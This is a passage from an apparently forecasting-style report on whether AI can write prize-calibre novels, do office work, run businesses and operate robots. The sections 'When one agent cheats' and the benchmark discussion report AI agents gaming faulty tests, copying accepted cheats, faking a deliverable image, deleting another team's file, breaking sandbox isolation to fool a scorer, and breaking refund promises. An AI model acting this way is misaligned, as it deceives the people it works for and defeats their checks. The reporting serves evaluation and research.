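They would also need many different novels. Only 12 pairs with eight readers each would still give 96 comparisons, but readers of the same pair often agree, so each extra reader adds less information. If readers agreed as much as the MFA-trained readers did on excerpts, the margin of error would grow from 10 points to about 24. With general readers, who hardly agreed, it would grow to about 14. Testers who want expert readers would therefore learn more by spending their money on more books and fewer readers per book.

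What an AI win would show depends on which human novels it is compared with. Beating an average published novel would show that AI had met the moderate scenario's standard or slightly exceeded it. Testing the rapid scenario requires a comparison with the best novels of a year, but expert readers would recognise those once they were on sale. To avoid this, publishers could lend testers their planned prize entries months before publication, and the testers could print the AI novels in the same format. After the prize committee announced its shortlist, the testers could calculate how often readers had preferred an AI novel to a shortlisted one.

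Testers would also have to decide in advance how many drafts the AI could write and who could choose among them. If a model writes 200 novels and an experienced editor picks the best, the editor has done work that many writers find very hard. The simplest rule would be to let the AI choose its own entry.

### What editors and buyers can tell us

An editor's offer of publication is a more natural test of the moderate scenario. Editors know the market and risk their employer's money, so an offer is stronger evidence than a favourable answer in a survey. But editors reject good books too. In the early 1980s, the novelist Doris Lessing sent out a manuscript under the name Jane Somers, and her own British publisher turned it down. A few rejections of an AI novel would prove little, so testers would have to send out comparable human manuscripts alongside it. They would also have to deceive the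 editors or warn them that some manuscripts were by AI, and a warning could change the editors' decisions.

Sales depend even more on things outside the text. J. K. Rowling's *The Cuckoo's Calling* sold modestly in 2013 under the pseudonym Robert Galbraith, then became a bestseller when a newspaper revealed the real author. Suspicion of AI use can also raise sales. Pereira (2026) reports in *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* that a French novel at the centre of an AI scandal sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, with sales peaking after the accusations.

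Sales figures also exclude fiction that people generate for themselves. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analysed over 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that more than a third involved some kind of fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, and some repeatedly asked for variations of the same story. This shows demand for AI fiction, but people who want many versions of a favourite story are looking for something quite different from what prize judges want.

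### Could an AI novel win a Pulitzer or a Booker?

An AI can't win the Pulitzer Prize for fiction in its own name. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* limits the prize to an "American author", who must be a citizen, a permanent resident or someone whose main home has long been the United States. However, the 2027 book rules don't mention AI. They accept self-published books that the public can buy in print, and anyone can enter one for $75. An American could apparently enter an AI-written novel without breaking a stated rule. The omission is odd because the Pulitzer Prizes ask music entrants whether they used AI and what it contributed.

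The Booker Prize Foundation is stricter, at least for translated fiction. Its *The Bukhman International Booker Prize 2027 Rules & submissions* (2026) requires both the author and the translator to be human, and excludes any book containing AI-written text. The main Booker Prize, for novels originally written in English, goes to the best eligible work "in the opinion of the judges", according to the foundation's *Enter the Booker Prize*. That page has no clause on AI, but the full rules are in a separate document. The Women's Prize for Fiction (2025) required a single human author for its 2026 prize and excluded both AI text and ghostwriting.

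Under these rules, an AI could write the best novel of the decade and still be ineligible for the International Booker. The scenario's "prize-calibre" therefore has to mean that a novel would be good enough for the prize if the judges could consider it, and nobody can observe that directly.

The standard for winning also varies. The International Booker judges must award the prize every year, even when the books are weaker. The Pulitzer board can withhold its prize, and did so for fiction in 2012 even though a jury had nominated three finalists. A sensible test would therefore compare an AI novel with several years of shortlisted books.

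### Books that won prizes with some help from AI

AI-assisted writing has already won many smaller prizes. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* collects cases ranging from one page of AI-generated text to nearly a whole book.

| Work | Prize | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *The Land of Machine Memories*, story | Second prize in a Chinese science-fiction contest, 2023 | Prompted an AI over 66 rounds; it produced the prose, the title and the pen name |
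| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, novel | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | Wrote nearly all of it; ChatGPT contributed to about one page of 143 |
| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, web novel | AlphaPolis grand prize and readers' choice, 2025 | Wrote a minority of the text, by the author's own account |
| *Genome Tower*, story | Nikkei Hoshi grand prize, 2026 | Apparently everything except naming a fictional disease |
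| *Erinnerung*, story | Nikkei Hoshi excellence award, 2026 | Heavily rewrote ChatGPT's material and changed the ending |
| *C'était ça ou mourir*, novel | Prix du Roman Fnac, 2026 | Unknown; the author denied using AI |
| *The Blue Fighter*, story | Caine Prize, 2026 | Disputed; the author denies using AI |

The AlphaPolis novel comes closest to showing that AI can write a winning book. It was long, AI wrote most of it, and it won both the judges' award and the readers' vote. But AlphaPolis runs contests for light fantasy serials, which are judged by a very different standard from the Booker's, and outsiders don't know how much the author planned and corrected. The publisher later cancelled the print edition. The Chinese story had the least human writing, and the test was blind because the organiser hid the experiment from the judges. But it was an easy test, since 18 stories shared second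 prize and 90 of about 200 entries won something.

The Hoshi award, a Japanese prize for very short science fiction, allows AI, and its organisers ask entrants whether they used it. In 2026, they counted 491 of 2,107 entries, or 23%, as partly AI-created, yet three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If AI made no difference and the division had the same mix of entries, at least three of the four winners would have used it about 4% of the time. But one of the three had apparently used AI only to name a disease, which weakens the evidence that it gave an advantage. An earlier Hoshi prizewinner, Kamome Ashizawa, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and the story that won was mostly Ashizawa's own writing.

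The most famous case of 2026 is the hardest to interpret. In September, the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's leading literary prize, put Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") on its first list of 16 novels. The novel won the Fnac prize on 21 September, and an anonymous X account accused Orélien of having AI write nearly all of it. Four days later the Académie removed it from the list, calling it "in all likelihood very largely" the product of AI, as Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports.

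At first the evidence came from detection software. 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported that the detectors clearly contradicted one another. A month later, the Academy's president told RTL, in *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), that the detectors had all agreed. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, argued that institutions had sacrificed the author to protect their own authority, and that people are too quick to suspect Black writers of fraud. In the excerpt experiment, Pangram flagged none of the human texts but missed 97% of the fine-tuned AI ones, so a book that isn't flagged may still be AI-written.

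Then, on 21 October, Orélien's Quebec publisher, Éditions du Boréal, announced that outside experts had found traces of AI tools in the metadata of some of his working files. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that Boréal stopped reprinting the novel and ended its collaboration with him. A week before the announcement, Orélien had insisted that no sentence in the book came from a machine. According to Yu, Boréal still didn't know how much AI he had used. Such traces can show that someone ran a file through an AI tool, but not whether the tool wrote a chapter or tidied the punctuation.

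If AI wrote nearly all of the novel, AI prose got through the Goncourt's first selection and won a national prize, and the rapid scenario's standard for fiction is close. If AI only helped with corrections, we learn nothing from the case about AI's ability. A case like this couldn't settle the Marcus and Brundage bet, which requires "Pulitzer-caliber" books with little or no human involvement. A judge would need the prompts, the drafts and the editing history, and Chauvin reports that Orélien couldn't produce drafts from before autumn 2025.

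Prize organisers have tightened their rules in response. The Caine Prize for African writing opened a review of its 2026 winner, Simbarashe Kundizeza, after Pangram flagged almost all of his story, and it had announced no finding by 21 October. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that the 2027 prize bars AI-generated text even if a person has rewritten it, and that publishers must declare any AI use for every story they enter. Such rules may well be right for a prize, but they also mean that fewer prizes will produce honest evidence about AI, because anyone who enters AI fiction has a reason to hide it.

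### Does literary merit need a human author?

The Goncourt Academy said its role is to honour literature written by humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Dancey-Downs takes the same side in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. On this view, a novel is something a person has done as well as a text. Readers admire the effort and the risk, and they may care whether the writer knows the life the novel describes. Kundizeza said that his story drew on his family's experiences. If a model with no family had written the same sentences, many readers would feel that they had lost something. A blind test leaves out what these readers value because it hides who wrote the text.

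Supporters of blind judgement reply that a text should stand on its own. The critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley famously argued in 1946 that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. People admire *Beowulf* without knowing who composed it. Three French entrepreneurs took this view in October 2026 when they launched the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction written with AI. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026) quotes their statement that "only the work itself matters". The Bookseller's *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France* reports that they still require entrants to disclose their tools and methods.

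*Know Your Author* (2026) tested how much ordinary readers care whether a story was written by AI. About 250 people each rated one of two short stories, which was credited to a human, credited to AI, or left unlabelled. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences weren't statistically significant. If the groups were of equal size, the AI label could plausibly have lowered ratings by as much as 0.6 points compared with the human label, or raised them by as much as 0.2, so the experiment rules out a large penalty but not a modest one. Readers might also mind AI authorship more in a novel that takes a week to read, or in one that is presented as testimony.

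A prize-worthy novel has to impress good judges now, which is a lower standard than greatness. David Hume argued in 1757 that the best evidence of literary merit is admiration that lasts across generations and countries. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, for example, sold poorly in 1851, and critics came to see it as a masterpiece only in the 1920s. On this view, nobody could know by 2030 whether AI had written a great novel. The same is true of every human novel published this year, and the Booker judges still choose a winner.

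A blind test suits the scenario, which is about what AI can do. Whether an AI deserves a prize is a separate question that depends on what prizes are for. A jury could agree that an AI had written the best book of the year and still reasonably give the award to a person.

Length is *directly measurable*. So is factual consistency, if careful readers look for contradictions or testers use a checker they have first tried on planted ones. Style is *directly measurable* by blind comparison, and fine-tuned AI has already outperformed trained imitators over short excerpts. Originality is *measurable by proxy*, by how much a model's plots overlap with one another and with older books. Present-day literary worth is also *measurable by proxy*, by having a panel compare whole AI novels with shortlisted ones, which takes a thousand hours of reading or more. Lasting worth is *observable only after the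 fact*, probably by future generations of readers.

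## Can AI do office work and run a business?

In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI outperforms every customer-service, paralegal and administrative worker, negotiates book and film contracts, and runs the publisher and the studio as well as highly competent chief executives would. People's main remaining job is "setting high-level vision". An accountant can check a bookkeeper's entries in an afternoon, but finding out whether a studio head chose the right films takes years. AI now completes about two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Most of the evidence on AI as a manager comes from having it run vending machines.

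### From 6 freelance projects to 99

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers have already done for pay. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to Import AI (2026). Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

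The AI gets the client's brief and files, works alone and delivers finished files. Human evaluators compare these with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
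| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the rates. The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

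Better working arrangements explain part of it. In July, the testers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending them back for changes. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and other models up to $50. The average project had paid about $600. If every Fable 5 attempt had cost the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, including the failed attempts. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same limit would lower that to about $360, plus the wages of whoever sorts the good work from the bad.

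Sorting good work from bad is hard because AI can't yet be trusted to do it. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, according to 新智元. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and evaluators could detect the fake only by opening the model. A judge needs to use the right professional software and look at the result as a client would, and AI agents are weak at both.

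In the original tests, evaluators marked down about 46% of deliveries for poor quality, 36% for missing or unfinished parts, 18% for broken files and 15% for inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next. Some deliveries had more than one of these problems. Fable 5.2 still fails on about 141 projects, many of them probably in design and video, where small visual mistakes can ruin otherwise competent work.

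The index provides little evidence about the office jobs in the scenario because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking with a client or belonging to a team. This excludes most customer service and much administration. They also didn't measure how often a second freelancer's work would match the first's. If it would match only 80% of the time, an AI score of 41.3% would be about half the human level.

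### Why does the same model score 21% and 74%?

Opus 5.5 completed about 21% of Remote Labor Index projects but scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts the highest score at 75.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The gap is wider for GPT-5.5, which scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index and about 85% on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations.

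First, the tasks are different. GDPval and APEX-Agents consist mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model much better than animation or architectural drawings. Their instructions also tend to be more complete. A GDPval task comes with the relevant material and usually asks for one or two files, while a freelance commission may require a dozen matching files.

Strict scoring magnifies small weaknesses. If a project has ten parts and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. A client who needs all ten would reject most of the projects, even though 90% of the parts were right. GDPval's scoring is less strict. Experts choose between an AI's work and a professional's without knowing which is which, and a tie counts in the AI's favour. An AI can therefore win with work that still needs correction, if the professional's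 work needs more.

GDPval and APEX-Agents are the more relevant tests for the paralegals and administrators in the scenario. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. Those fields are a sensible choice for comparing expensive models, but they leave out most of the routine work in the scenario.

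An employer's standard can be harder to meet than any of these. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index. Because Epoch AI does research, its tasks are probably harder than a typical administrator's.

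### Eight calls in a row

A customer-service worker has to handle the same problem correctly every time. In 2024, the company Sierra tested this with τ-bench, in which one AI serves customers and another plays the customer. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail cases on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. Scores have since risen, and GPT-5.2 reached 98.7% on a later version about telephone and internet service. At that rate, a company taking 10,000 calls a day would mishandle about 130. Whether AI beats the company's staff depends on how many calls the staff mishandle and how serious the mistakes are.

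Simulated customers are also easier to serve than real ones. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. A fair test would randomly assign real callers to AI or to experienced staff, then count how many in each group had to call back within a month.

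In bookkeeping, an early mistake can spoil later work. In 2025, the accounting company Penrose had several models close a real software firm's books month by month. The best were over 95% accurate in the first months but fell below 85% as uncorrected errors carried forward. When the totals didn't match, some models used unrelated transactions to fill the gap, which passed the automatic check but made the books worse. A one-month test would not have shown the problem. Today's models would probably do much better.

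### AI shopkeepers

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have let AI run small shops, simulated and real. The AI chooses the stock, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. In the real shops, people do the physical work.

| Trial | Length | Money | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (simulated, 2025) | Up to 2,000 messages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into $2,218 on average | Took a late delivery for a crisis; tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI |
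| Anthropic's office shop (real, 2025) | About a month | Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned $1,000 into less than $800 | Sold metal cubes below cost; told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom (real, 2025) | About three weeks | Lost more than $1,000 | Gave away its stock, including a games console, after reporters showed it forged documents |
| Vending-Bench 2 (simulated, 2026) | One simulated year | Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 | Promised refunds and didn't pay them |

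In the first simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average finished with far more than the $844 made by the one human who tried it. But one untrained person is a very weak baseline, and the model's worst run lost money. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the second simulation, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made.

The same kind of model made money in a simulation but lost money in an office, partly because real customers try things that a simulation leaves out. Anthropic's staff talked the model running their shop into giving discounts, and the reporters tried to outwit the one running their machine. Ordinary shoppers would be less hostile, but a company's suppliers and rivals have much more to gain from deceiving it than these office workers did.

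Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive, and weeks that lost money almost disappeared. Anthropic credited this mostly to simple procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive helped little, approving requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop's agent was also ready to agree to an onion futures contract, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee pointed out the ban. These trials used models from 2025 and early 2026, so they are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for than to what AI can do now.

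Small negotiations are easier to score because testers can compare prices. In another Anthropic trial, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Stronger models got better prices, and the employees with weaker models didn't seem to notice. A film contract is harder to score because it has many terms besides the price, and some, such as sequel rights, may prove valuable or worthless ten years later.

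### When one agent cheats

A company run by AI would probably use many agents that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. It also got instructions not to use tricks to pass the test, and to report a task it couldn't complete.

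When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for instance by writing code that returned a wrong answer because the test expected it. In most experiments, Vaid then showed agents a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

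All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect weakened in some conditions. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, compared with 32% without the earlier exposure. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

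Opus 5.5 does cheat in other settings. The security company Gray Swan tests agents on 25 scenarios in which they could cheat on an ordinary task, and repeats each version five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
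|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has published results for 20 models. The ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

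Even the lowest cheating rate adds up over a company's many tasks. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of tasks and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one cheat in a hundred tasks would be 55%. At 4.1%, it would be 98%. Everyday work may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, which would lower these figures. But Vaid's results suggest that the tasks wouldn't be independent, because one accepted cheat can change what every agent with access to the record does next. A company's error rate could then be much higher than tests of individual agents would predict.

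Large groups of agents have already cheated outside such experiments. Faisal reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a security test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Some attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. Hidden tests are much harder to write for a marketing plan or a supplier contract than for code. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can train an agent to chase a displayed balance or score at the expense of its real task, even in fields it wasn't trained on. Chief executives and other managers follow numbers such as revenue every day, so a trial that scored an AI only by its reported profit could reward it for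 chasing that number at the expense of its real task.

### Why executives are hard to score

Boards struggle to judge human chief executives too, because they can't see what another leader would have done with the same staff, products and competitors. Luck can also affect results much more than skill does. Suppose a highly competent chief executive raises a company's annual return on assets by one percentage point, while luck typically moves it up or down by five. Testers would need about 390 companies run by AI and 390 run by ordinary executives for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. With one company in each group, the trial would take about 390 years.

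Business results can also take a long time to appear. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business soon after its release in November. A few weeks of sales could show whether the idea attracts customers, but a publisher or film studio may wait years for a decision to bring in income, and one hit can hide the losses from a dozen bad choices. An AI executive could also raise this year's profit by cutting staff training or maintenance, leaving its successor to bear the cost.

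Researchers have still measured the effects of some management practices. Bloom and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned Indian textile plants to receive advice on practices such as quality control and stock-keeping, and productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year. Testers could do the same in a chain of similar shops by randomly choosing which branches an AI manages. If the AI raised returns by five percentage points rather than one, 16 branches in each group would be enough to detect the effect. The result would be strong evidence of how well AI can run a shop, where many decisions repeat, but much weaker evidence of how well it can decide whether to buy a rival or close a division.

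Testers could also give AI and experienced executives past companies' records up to the point of a difficult decision, then ask a panel to compare their plans without knowing who wrote them. The panel would judge how convincing each plan sounds. Running a company also requires persuading staff to carry out the plan and noticing when it is failing, so a trial of those skills would need to run for months with real people and let the AI correct its own mistakes.

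AI's performance on a bounded office task, such as resolving a complaint or closing a month's accounts, is *directly measurable*. Whether AI outperforms every worker in those jobs is *measurable by proxy*, for the same reason as with programmers. The profit AI makes running a small shop is *directly measurable* over several months. Whether AI can run a large organisation as well as a highly competent chief executive is *observable only after the fact*, and even then, separating skill from luck would take results from many companies.

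## Can robots do ordinary physical work?

In the rapid scenario, a household robot can do chores and plumbing repairs in any home in the world, make the most popular local hot drink, and put the dishes away according to local custom. Factory robots can do the full range of tasks that demand the highest dexterity, and very safe self-driving taxis can go anywhere off-road that a competent driver can. Actual robots have improved very quickly since August 2026, but the best AI still fails more than half the time on one varied test with real robot arms. Robots succeed most often where the surroundings and the task hardly change.

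### What it takes to prove 99%

The survey's most precise physical test is Karger and colleagues' household-robot question, which requires a robot to succeed in more than 99% of attempts at four of five chores.

The 299 attempts without a failure that this takes come from a simple formula, which also works for other thresholds. If attempts are independent, a robot with reliability *r* gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability *rⁿ*, so for 95% confidence testers need

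$$r^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

| Reliability to prove | Attempts needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A robot that truly succeeds 99.5% of the time would complete 299 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time, so requiring a perfect run would reject many good robots. A fairer test would use 2,000 attempts at each chore and allow up to 12 failures. The 99.5% robot would then pass about four times in five, and a 99% robot would still pass less than 5% of the time.

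Even an impressive demonstration can fall short of this standard. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, describes a DYNA Robotics system that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. It failed about five times, and a robot that was only 99% reliable would do at least as well in about 15% of such runs.

The calculation also assumes that testers spread their attempts over many homes. Suppose a robot works perfectly in 95% of homes but always fails in the other 5%, because it can't open a certain kind of dishwasher. If testers try it 300 times in one home, it has a 95% chance of a perfect score. If they try it ten times in each of 30 homes, the chance falls to 21%, and with one attempt in each of 300 homes it is almost zero.

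Testers must also decide what counts as an attempt. Toyota Research Institute (2019) asked how people would feel about a dishwasher-loading robot that broke a dish once a week. If the family uses 20 dishes a day and the robot loads them all at once, it handles 99.3% of dishes safely, which is above the threshold, but only 86% of loads.

The comparison with the median human also needs data. People could do the same chores in the same homes, and judges could rate the results without knowing whether a person or a robot did the work. People make mistakes at housework, so the 99% requirement may be stricter than the human comparison.

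### Doubling in two months

The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, a test in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra controlled the robot and succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed on this test before. Earlier models had failed all 143 attempts at the T-shirt task. Their average success rate was therefore probably below about 2%, by the same arithmetic as above, but that did not predict how the next model would perform.

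Other tests show a similar jump. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over one year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground's headline figure, a more than ninefold gain in "relative capabilities", is easier to misread because it appears to describe the best system's odds of beating π0, an older robot model. If those odds are now 104 to 1, a ninefold rise means going from winning about 92% of comparisons to 99%.

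If the recent pace holds, Playground projects that within a year the best system will finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, at about $12 per task. That might still be too expensive for the scenario, which limits the computing cost to what a human professional would be paid for the same task. For example, a person paid $20 an hour earns $3.33 for ten minutes of loading a dishwasher.

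Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model gets five practice episodes per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and details. This variety makes the test a better guide to how a model would perform in an unfamiliar home than a test that repeats one scene, but a simulation can only approximate how a wet glass slips or a stiff drawer sticks.

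Language models often understand a task better than they can perform it. In another simulation, RoboColiseum, four of them beat specialised robot models at spatial reasoning and following instructions, but all four lost to a specialised model at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. It succeeded when the testers told it to hold the handles.

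### 96% on a Mercedes-Benz production line

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's newest model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. Google tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Their success rate was 96%, the highest recent figure.

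This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the speed of the line. If the robots made 50 attempts, the true success rate could be from 86% to over 99%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%. If a robot picked one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift.

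According to Apptronik's chief executive, the robots' model also had a few weeks of extra training for the job, after which it improved greatly and did only slightly worse on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). This is good evidence that a company can quickly teach a humanoid a particular factory job, but a household robot would have to work in each new kitchen without weeks of training for it.

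Google's own results on other tasks are much more uneven. The table's figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5 come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), and those for its predecessor, released in July, come from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
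| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Pick things up from a table | Gemini Robotics 2 | 68% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Pick things up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 46% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |

The robot was far better at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in, probably because screwing one in requires lining up the threads. Small differences in a task's wording can therefore greatly change the result.

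To test the scenario's claim about factories, testers would need a list of the most dexterous factory jobs, and factories keep creating new ones. Rivière and Denain found that warehouse robots already pick up items of varying weight and fragility with over 99% reliability. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed. But as of February, no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case, and robots had completed only parts of the process of assembling flat-pack furniture.

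### Why a stranger's kitchen is harder

The best evidence from unfamiliar homes comes from the company Physical Intelligence. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes, then had it tidy bedrooms in homes that weren't in the data. According to Rivière and Denain, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. These results show that robots can use some skills in new places, but the trials covered few homes and chores. The trials also predate this autumn's jump in test scores, so today's robots may do considerably better.

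Variety within a home may be a bigger obstacle for robots than moving to a new home. A robot that can load an empty dishwasher may not find room for the last bowl in a nearly full one, and dried egg is harder to remove than fresh egg. Rivière and Denain found no tests of such variations. A factory can keep the same bins in the same places, but the objects in a home change as a family buys new pans or leaves a toy in the sink.

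Small errors matter more when a robot touches things. As Rivière and Denain point out, a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. It must also control its grip, because it will drop the glass if it grips too weakly and break it if it grips too hard. Developers can cheaply train robots to navigate in simulation, but simulations reproduce physical contact less accurately.

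Rare problems are hard to prepare for. If one home in 1,000 has a tap that works in an unusual way, a sample of 104 homes has only about a 10% chance of including such a tap. A developer would need to sample about 3,000 homes for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and there are many such oddities.

Data about movement also takes a lot of work to collect. Developers can train language models on text that people have already written, but someone usually has to demonstrate a task to a robot or guide it through the motions. Physical Intelligence tested its robots on a set of difficult tasks, such as opening a lock with a key. It collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks, and the robots succeeded about 52% of the time. A company that sold thousands of robots could collect far more data, but few people will buy robots that are unreliable.

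When a robot gets stuck, a person can take over by remote control. Loki Robotics, whose robots have cleaned offices and campuses for months, used remote operators in many unusual situations. Such help could make a robot useful sooner, but it would invalidate a test of what the robot can do alone. Testers would have to cut the robot's link to human operators or record every intervention as a failure.

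Robots also typically took three to ten times as long as people in February. That may not matter to an owner who is out at work. The survey's robot question sets no separate speed requirement, but the rapid scenario requires the robot to be faster than most people.

### Under the sink

The scenario's plumbing claim covers only problems that arise while the robot is doing the dishes. Most of the difficulties would still be familiar to a plumber: a dark cupboard, awkward angles, corroded parts and a fitting that may break if turned too hard.

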